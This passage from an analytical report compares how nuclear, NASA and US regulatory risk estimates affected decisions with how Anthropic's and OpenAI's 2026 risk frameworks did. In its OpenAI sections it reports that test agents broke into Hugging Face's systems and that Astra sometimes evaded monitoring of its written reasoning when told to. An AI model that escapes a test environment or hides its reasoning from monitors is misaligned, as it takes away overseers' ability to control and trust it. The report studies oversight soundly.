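| Plants that made modifications | 39 | 72 |
| Average yearly chance of core damage from a blackout, per reactor | 1.6 in 100,000 | 1.0 in 100,000 |
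| Radiation exposure avoided | 145,000 person-rem | 178,000 person-rem |
| Total cost | $61.5 million | $187 million |
| Cost per person-rem avoided | About $420 | About $1,050 |

Before the rule, the average chance of such an accident was 4.2 in 100,000 per reactor per year. For 100 reactors, that means one about every 240 years, compared with one every 1,000 years afterwards. Many plants bought extra generators, which the NRC had not expected, and these accounted for three-quarters of the cost. An accurate cost forecast would have made the decision much closer under the guideline of $1,000 per person-rem that the NRC had tried out in 1983. However, the extra generators also made plants easier to run, which the NRC had not counted as a benefit.

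The reduction in risk is an estimate, mostly from the plants' own calculations. The NRC checked one of the inputs against records of real power cuts, and eight plants appeared to have underestimated, by factors of 2 to 39, how often they lost outside power.

Estimates can also lead an agency to do nothing. NRC staff studied whether reactors' cooling pump seals, which might leak during a blackout, needed a separate rule. In 1999 they decided that no new requirement would be worth its cost, partly because the blackout rule had already made such accidents less likely.

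### Numerical goals for nuclear safety

After Three Mile Island, the NRC also tried to define how safe is safe enough. Its 1986 goals state that a plant should add no more than 0.1% to either the risk of sudden accidental death or the risk of fatal cancer for people living nearby. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) describes a two-year trial of an earlier version, in which staff found most of the agency's past decisions consistent with the goals. The result depended on how staff applied the goals and treated uncertainty, but it suggests that using the goals would have changed few of those decisions.

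The NRC's reactor safety goals were never a regulation. The staff paper *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001) reports that they mainly influenced the guidelines for deciding whether existing plants needed upgrades. In 1995 the NRC adopted a policy of using probabilistic assessment more widely, as far as the methods and data allowed, alongside its older engineering rules.

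Fixed limits on added risk have affected individual plants. When the power company Duke asked for two more years to meet a fire-protection standard, the NRC refused. According to EFMR's *Cumulative Effects of Regulation?*, a critical presentation, the delay would have added four times the largest acceptable increase in risk for a very safe plant and 40 times the limit for a riskier one. The presentation treats the refusal as an exception and says the NRC usually tolerates violations without any formal analysis.

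A limit like this also gives plant owners a reason to produce low risk estimates. The Union of Concerned Scientists compared two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. The owner first calculated that an accident was 13 times as likely at the newer plant, Watts Bar, as at its twin. After some recalculation, the ratio fell to two. The new figure may be more accurate, but the estimate changed this much without any change to the plant.

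The 1983 version of the NRC's safety goals left out sabotage because the agency saw no basis for measuring that risk. Sabotage is the danger at a nuclear plant most similar to deliberate misuse of AI.

### The Space Shuttle

NASA tried fault trees in the 1960s and gave them up because the results were so uncertain. By 1985 it was contrasting "numerical probability usage" in unmanned programmes with the "engineering judgment" it preferred for flights with astronauts.

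The shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated, asked people in the programme how likely a fatal failure had been. Working engineers said roughly 1 in 100 and managers said 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that, at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

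The estimates for the main engines show the same pattern:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of an engine failure ending a mission |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Feynman made a rough check against the test record. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and had failed seriously about 16 times, but only three of those failures came in the second half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. An engine runs for about 500 seconds on a flight, which gives:

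500 ÷ 250,000 = 1 in 500 per engine per mission

The boosters were solid-fuel rockets, which had a longer record. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, about 1 in 24. Feynman thought careful selection and inspection might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but not to 1 in 1,000.

The disagreement became visible in the numbers only after the accident. Before it, NASA had relied on rules about when equipment was fit to fly, which it gradually relaxed. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the boosters on earlier flights, in one case to a third of their radius. In a test, a seal had failed only when cut to a depth of one radius, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all. He compared them to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under a normal load, which has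 no safety factor.

The rule for the engines' turbine blades changed in a similar way. At first NASA wanted two samples to run without failure for twice as long as the part would have to last. Later it allowed blades to run for 1,375 seconds, the time at which inspectors had found the earliest cracks. Finally it stopped counting a crack as a failure. Feynman noted that a high limit mattered to the schedule, because one of Challenger's engines would almost reach it by the end of the flight.

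The shuttle's later record showed that 1 in 100 was a closer estimate of the chance of losing a shuttle on each flight than 1 in 100,000. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 and retired the fleet in 2011 after 135 flights. The probability of two or more losses in that many flights would have been about 39% if the chance per flight was 1 in 100, and about one in a million if it was 1 in 100,000.

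NASA later returned to numerical limits. For the capsules that Boeing and SpaceX built to carry astronauts, it set a maximum chance of losing the crew of 1 in 270 per mission. Before SpaceX's capsule first carried a crew in 2020, the estimated chance was 1 in 276. The final figure doesn't show whether engineers improved the capsule until it met the limit, as intended, or analysts revised their assumptions.

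### Required analysis of federal rules

Since 1981, US presidents have required agencies to estimate the costs and benefits of every major new regulation. Hahn and Tetlock (2008) reviewed the research in *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?* and found no evidence that such analysis had a significant general effect on regulatory decisions.

Leaded petrol is their best example of a number that changed a decision. The Reagan administration took office planning to scrap a rule phasing it out. Analysts then found that lead did far more damage to health than officials had realised, mainly by raising adults' blood pressure. The administration tightened the rule instead, and the analysts put the net benefit at $4–20 billion over four years.

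Most of the broader evidence is weaker. Farrow studied 69 proposed rules and found that the ones the White House rejected cost only slightly more per life saved than the ones it accepted. Morgenstern asked economists about 12 environmental rules they had worked on. They said the analysis had reduced costs in all 12 cases and increased benefits in five. But they were judging their own work, and some said the analysis settled details, such as how strict a rule should be, without changing the basic approach.

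The cost of saving a life varied more from rule to rule after 1986 than before. If agencies had used risk numbers to decide which dangers to tackle first, it should have varied less. In a set of 79 rules, the cost ranged from $100,000 per life for childproof lighters to $100 billion for a rule on solid waste.

Williams (2008), in *The Influence of Regulatory Economists in Federal Health and Safety Agencies*, thought Hahn and Tetlock's conclusion premature, because outsiders cannot see proposals that agencies changed or dropped before publishing them. Hahn and Tetlock also recognised that requiring an analysis might deter bad proposals without this showing up in the statistics. Williams interviewed senior economists in the agencies, who rated the influence of their work at about 5 on average, on a scale from 1 to 10, and thought it should be about 7.5.

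Williams also described being pressured to change numbers when he was chief economist on a seafood safety rule at the Food and Drug Administration. His team estimated that the rule would cost about ten times as much as it was worth. Managers told him not to come back unless he agreed to change the figures, and he gave in. Two scientists, one of them unfamiliar with the rule's details, then estimated that it would prevent half of all illness from seafood, which did not happen. When White House reviewers questioned the figures, their superiors told them to back off.

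Other economists reported subtler pressure. Most of the economists who did not complain of such pressure worked under a law that required decision makers to consider the analysis, not just under a presidential order.

Agencies rarely find out whether their forecasts were right. The White House budget office compared forecasts with results for 47 rules and found that agencies overestimated benefits more often than they underestimated them. Lutter (2013), in *Regulatory policy*, found suitable follow-up studies for only five rules, all on road safety.

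### Conditions that AI developers lack

The numbers affected decisions most when someone outside the organisation could examine them and reject the result. The NRC could refuse Duke's request, whereas NASA's managers judged their own programme. The seafood rule shows that a reviewer also needs enough independence to withstand political pressure. AI developers have outside reviewers, such as METR, but they usually depend on the developer for access and cannot stop a release. The EU's AI Office is closer to a regulator because it can require a company to justify its risk tiers, but each company still chooses how much risk to accept.

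A criterion also has to stay fixed when it becomes inconvenient. NASA had a clear rule for turbine blades, but the people who had to meet it could rewrite it. AI developers publish their capability thresholds in advance, but they can rewrite them too. Most developers also have no stated limit on the probability of harm with which to compare an estimate.

Finally, engineers could test many of the parts whose failures they were estimating. Before the blackout rule, the NRC expected a plant to start its emergency generators successfully 69 times in a row. A generator that works 99% of the time would manage this about half the time:

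0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.50

AI developers can test their safeguards repeatedly too and could include the results in their risk reports, but each result goes out of date once attackers find a new way through.

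## What happened when AI developers put their risk reasoning in writing

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI managed catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic dropped a promise that tied its work to capability thresholds and began publishing assessments of the risk from its models. OpenAI kept its promise in place, and one of its models triggered it in August.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or release models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". If the safeguards were not ready, the company would have to pause. Version 3.0, published on 24 February, removed that language. It also specifies safeguards only one capability level ahead, whereas the old policy specified them two levels ahead.

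Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that the risk from AI depends on what every leading developer does, so a company that paused alone could fall behind less careful rivals and lose its ability to do safety research. The company also cited the effort its existing safeguards had taken. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued that no one can yet achieve the strictest level of security against theft.

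Anthropic's old promise to pause already had an exception. GovAI traces it to a footnote in the first version, which let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being close to causing a catastrophe. The second version extended the exception to any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many readers had still thought the promise was binding. Some complained that Anthropic had let it look firmer than it was, and others argued that it had been firmer than the company now suggested.

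On either reading, the change weakens trust in all written commitments, because a company that can withdraw a promise to pause can also withdraw a published risk tolerance.

The two GovAI researchers who assessed the new policy disliked it at first but later changed their minds. They saw three options for a company that could not put its promised safeguards in place in time. It could pause and fall behind, use the exit and argue that its model added little risk, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last because it was honest and because they had never thought a pause likely. But they expected the change to make the release of unacceptably risky models more likely. They also thought a pause would have alarmed the public in a way that a report admitting to high risk would not, and worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

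Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. In April, it added a statement that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. It also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk assessments and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, was still current in mid-November.

### The cost of admitting that a model has crossed a threshold

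Anthropic also said it rewrote the policy because the old version gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. Crossing one could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a developer expects to lose $2 billion in trust and legal costs if outsiders discover that it kept quiet about a model past the threshold. If declaring the threshold crossed means a pause that costs $5 billion, a developer that cares only about money will keep quiet even when it is certain. If declaring it means only writing a report that costs $100 million, the developer will speak up once it thinks there is more than a 5% chance that the model has crossed:

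0.05 × $2 billion = $100 million

The less burdensome rule produces more honest declarations, but each declaration has less effect. In this example, the developer tells the truth and releases the model anyway.

Anthropic's own record contains some evidence of the pressure. Its old policy had a threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of such a model pursuing harmful goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced this threshold with a higher one.

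A company that wanted to avoid the consequences of crossing the threshold would have behaved this way, but so would one whose model fell short of it. Crossing it would probably also have added little work, because Anthropic had promised at the launch of Claude Opus 4.5 to report on the risk of sabotage by any clearly more capable model, and it published such a report on Opus 4.6 the same day.

Another remedy, besides making the consequences less burdensome, is to have an outside body decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. The consequences would stay the same, but the company that bears them would no longer make the decision. Anthropic kept the decision, and GovAI describes the result as a company "grading its own homework".

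### Ratings in words

Anthropic replaced the old promise with a commitment to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover all its public models and any internal model that poses significant extra risk. In each one, the company assesses the marginal risk from its own models and the absolute risk if the whole industry had similar models and practices, and weighs the risks against the benefits of its work.

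When it introduced the new policy, Anthropic wrote that these reports would "quantify risk across all our deployed models". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, gives its overall ratings in words. It rated the risk from automated AI research "very low", and the risks from sabotage by AI models and from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". For novel weapons, the rating was "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

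In an appendix on how it chooses which threats to prioritise, Anthropic says it sometimes makes rough numerical estimates of expected damage and sometimes reasons informally. It published none of these estimates. For sabotage, it gives priority to scenarios that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more, but without the original likelihood, a reader cannot turn that relative increase into a probability.

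The rating for harmful behaviour by the models themselves, which the first report called sabotage and the next one called misalignment, moved several times in six months:

| Date | Document | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | First Risk Report | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Risk update on Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | System card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | "Low" in the summary, later corrected to "very low" |
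| August 2026 | Second Risk Report | Low |

A reader can see that Anthropic thought the risk was rising, but not whether it had risen by a tenth or tenfold. The June correction replaced a wrong label in the summary to match the body of the document, and nothing else on the page, such as a number, would have exposed the mistake. Labels can also confuse careful readers. The rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the risk from automated research as staying at "low", although the February rating was "very low".

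Anthropic's second *Risk Report* (2026) is more systematic, and builds its misalignment rating from a chain of claims that each carry a likelihood word. One claim is that a model with severe, hidden and widespread harmful goals is "very unlikely". Another is that Anthropic's precautions are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such a model exists. Two readers could agree with both claims and still mean different things:

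- If "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely" means 70%, the chance of having such a model without effective precautions is 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.3%.
- If the phrases mean 10% and 55%, the chance is 0.10 × 0.45 = 4.5%.

The second figure is 15 times the first. Both are upper limits on the risk by this route, since a model with harmful goals might never act on them. The structure still lets a critic dispute one step in the reasoning without rejecting the whole rating.

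### Weighing risks against benefits

The February report concludes that Anthropic's development and release of models so far "pass a societal cost-benefit test". The benefits it describes include discounts of 70–75% for non-profit organisations, software connections that more than 10,000 scientists had used in four weeks, published safety methods that other developers have adopted, and advice to governments. Anthropic does not quantify the total benefits or the risks.

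The conclusion is therefore hard to dispute or confirm. Some people would call a yearly chance of catastrophe low whether it was one in 10,000 or one in 100. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the expected loss is $1 billion a year at one in 10,000, which a large AI company's benefits could plausibly exceed. At one in 100 it is $100 billion, which is much harder to exceed.

Anthropic also acknowledges that building powerful models may help other developers build similar ones sooner, perhaps with weaker safeguards, and that its ratings leave out this possible harm. It calls the effect hard to analyse and thinks it could either increase or reduce the overall risk. Anthropic expects its account of the benefits to matter more if the risks rise, so it has not yet had to use the test to decide a close case.

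### Looking for a decision

Each Risk Report is supposed to review major decisions made since the last one. The February report was the first, so it had none to review. The August report covers a decision that looks more promising, since Anthropic revealed an internal model, called Model 2, and said it had no plans to release it.

Anthropic has no plan to release "Model 2", and it is unclear how this relates to its risk assessment. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the model appears to be more powerful than Mythos, the strongest Claude model on the market, and that Anthropic was not slowing its development overall. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several plausible reasons for holding the model back, only some of which concern risk. Anthropic might have built it for specialised internal work, might consider it too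 dangerous, or might worry that it would help competitors catch up.

The August report also revised the February judgement on known chemical and biological weapons, after Anthropic found that its filters had not been running on contractors' conversations. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 contractors had access, outside vendors had vetted them, and the same fault had switched off the logging. Anthropic later searched the conversations and flagged 1,197 as high risk, most of them from its own staff or from deliberate safety testing.

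The filters were still off for these contractors when Anthropic published its February rating of "very low but not negligible". Writing the assessment did not expose the fault. The company had fixed it by April, four months before the second report came out, so the new rating reflected the change in safeguards rather than causing it. But the written February rating gave Anthropic a specific claim to withdraw. Without it, outsiders would have learned of the fault but not how far it had led the company to misjudge its own risk.

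### A threshold declared in a share prospectus

The new policy's threshold for automated research concerns the speed of AI progress. One way to meet it is for AI to double that speed, so that a year brings as much improvement as two years would have otherwise. The threshold is met if Anthropic expects the doubling, even if it hasn't happened yet.

Anthropic disclosed that it had met this threshold in the documents for its stock market flotation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the versions. In the first, dated 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later the company admitted that this had already occurred, and wrote that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of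 progress. The day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged that this model did not meet the threshold by itself. The two statements are compatible because the system card judgement concerns a single model and the announcement concerns the company's whole research effort.

This declaration gives some support to Anthropic's argument about incentives. Anthropic had worked to rule out a threshold for research automation under its old policy, but it declared a threshold met based on a forecast under the new one, which attaches less demanding consequences. But the evidence had also grown stronger in the meantime. In August, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at less than twofold. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated 1.97 from Anthropic's figures, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had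 not been crossed.

A company can face lawsuits if its prospectus hides a material risk, which favours disclosure. Investors may also welcome news that the company's AI is speeding up its research. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed a week after the declaration, offered 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or roughly $58–64 billion in total.

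The effects of the declaration are less clear. When Anthropic announced it, the company was still "evaluating the implications". The policy contains plans for this stage, such as recording all critical AI development work and using AI to watch for dangerous behaviour by staff and models. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company finished one related goal, an automated system for finding ways round its safeguards on biological weapons, on 6 October, almost three months early and before it declared the threshold met. The more demanding measures are recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the prospectus as confirming that the company would not slow down by itself, and thought it played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety.

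Outsiders cannot check the forecast behind the declaration either. Anthropic removed its predictions for future models from the material that METR could discuss publicly, because they might help competitors.

### OpenAI before the Astra finding

OpenAI began to slow its research before it applied its threshold to Astra. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, agents running a different unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

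OpenAI stopped research runs that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, and let each restart only once it met new security requirements. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In early August an OpenAI engineer told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

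### What the Critical threshold did

OpenAI's Critical level requires safeguards during development as well as before release. On 6 August, after a few days of test results, the company concluded that it could not rule out this level for Astra in cybersecurity. It announced the finding the next day.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the measures that followed, which applied to Astra in particular. The company required its strictest security for all work involving Astra and paused any work that fell short. It already monitored its strongest models when they used tools in training and testing, and it extended this monitoring to all internal use of Astra with tools. Monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A significant number of Astra projects were still on hold on 18 August.

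These consequences did not keep OpenAI from declaring within days, without waiting for proof, that it might have crossed a threshold. This counts against the idea that burdensome consequences always prevent such declarations. But OpenAI had already paused much of the affected work because of the security incident, so the declaration was less disruptive than it would have been a month earlier.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and judged its safeguards good enough for release. It supported this with test results. Astra refused 91.5% of the harmful hacking requests in a set designed to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, a reduction of about four-fifths:

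8.5 ÷ 41 ≈ 0.21

In the formula for added expected deaths, this is a large fall in b. But Astra is a better hacker than Sol, which raises u, and OpenAI published no limit on the risk that b and u could produce together. Its standard was still that safeguards should "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The threshold made the company stop and strengthen its safeguards, but did not specify how strong they had to be.

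OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first announcement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports a result that counted against release. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their written reasoning, and Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote. When testers instructed Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI went ahead because Astra had behaved better overall and had other safeguards. This was a judgement about residual risk, for which the framework gave no number.

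OpenAI released Astra with limits on the capability that had caused the concern. Only a handful of partners would get its most advanced hacking functions at first (Fortune, 2026). The same article says OpenAI sees sales to companies that want to defend themselves against hackers as a critical source of revenue. Restricting these functions to approved customers therefore suited its business plans as well as its safety policy.

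### The training run that OpenAI delayed

OpenAI held back some training for longer than two weeks. On 18 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather more evidence that its models behave as it intends. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

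The Critical threshold only partly explains this delay, because it concerns what a model can do, and OpenAI was also waiting for evidence of how its models behave. In its post of 18 August, the company said it now required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training and needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework.

The rewritten framework that OpenAI promised that month had not appeared by mid-November, so the April 2025 version remained in force. On 18 November the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its current safeguards. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarises it. OpenAI now monitors its models in most internal and external uses, having learned from the July incident that isolated test environments alone could not contain them. It changed these practices before updating the written policy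 that was supposed to govern them.

### Which decisions followed from what

The table sorts the main decisions by their most likely cause.

| Decision | Most likely cause | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic adds ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Capability threshold | Strong: the company gave this reason |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks (summer 2026) | Security incident | Strong: the company gave this reason |
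| OpenAI pauses and monitors Astra work (August 2026) | Capability threshold | Strong: the rules were specific to Astra |
| OpenAI restricts Astra's hacking functions (September 2026) | Capability threshold, perhaps also sales strategy | Moderate |
| OpenAI holds back its largest training run (until 28 August 2026) | Stricter standards for alignment and security | Moderate: the security incident and the Astra finding both lay behind the new standards |
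| Anthropic holds back Model 2 (August 2026) | Unknown | Weak: several explanations fit |
| Anthropic raises its misalignment rating (August 2026) | Risk assessment after security incidents | Strong, but no change of plan is known to have followed |

Capability thresholds probably changed what both companies did in two cases, but no known decision to train, release or withhold a model can be clearly traced to a published risk assessment.

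This is weaker evidence against risk assessments than it looks. Anthropic had published only two full reports, and none of its overall ratings is known to have been above "low". A company that thinks its risks are low has no reason to change course, so the situation in which the reports would matter most has not yet arisen. The reports may also have influenced decisions in private, a possibility that complicated the studies of American regulation too.

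The comparison also mixes two differences, whether a company judged capability or risk and whether the result required a response. OpenAI had a capability threshold with a required response, while Anthropic's Risk Reports assess risk but set no rating at which the company must stop. A risk rating with a required response might have changed decisions too. A capability threshold without one might have changed nothing, and Anthropic's declaration about automated research comes close to this case. The company crossed a capability threshold, and its first public response was to study the implications.

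### Law, rivals, publicity and incidents

Anthropic might have written much of its Risk Reports without the new policy. GovAI notes that the reports broadly match the assessments already expected under California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU's code of practice. The European Commission gained its power to fine providers only five days before OpenAI's announcement about Astra. The US government was also working out how to evaluate models before release, and a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay. A company that expected close scrutiny from regulators had reasons to be careful regardless of its own framework.

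Competition pushed AI developers both toward and away from caution. Anthropic dropped its pause partly because it feared falling behind. But in June it had also released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable hacking model, and told Axios that it was being "deliberately more conservative". OpenAI restricted Astra three months later, which might have been harder to justify to customers if Anthropic, its main competitor, had released everything.

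Announcing a dangerous capability can also advertise a strong model. OpenAI gave the Astra story to Axios before anyone else, a few weeks before the model went on sale. The company may still have been sincere about the finding, since it delayed work and added monitoring as a result. But the argument about incentives leaves out the commercial benefits that declaring a threshold crossed can bring.

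Of these influences, the July incident is the one whose effect is hardest to separate from the threshold's. OpenAI says the incident led to its two-week pause in training and taught it lessons that shaped Astra's safeguards, and Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its misalignment rating. Both companies were already more worried about hacking by AI when they made their decisions in August. It would be clearer how much a written rule can do by itself if a model crossed a threshold when there had been no recent incident.
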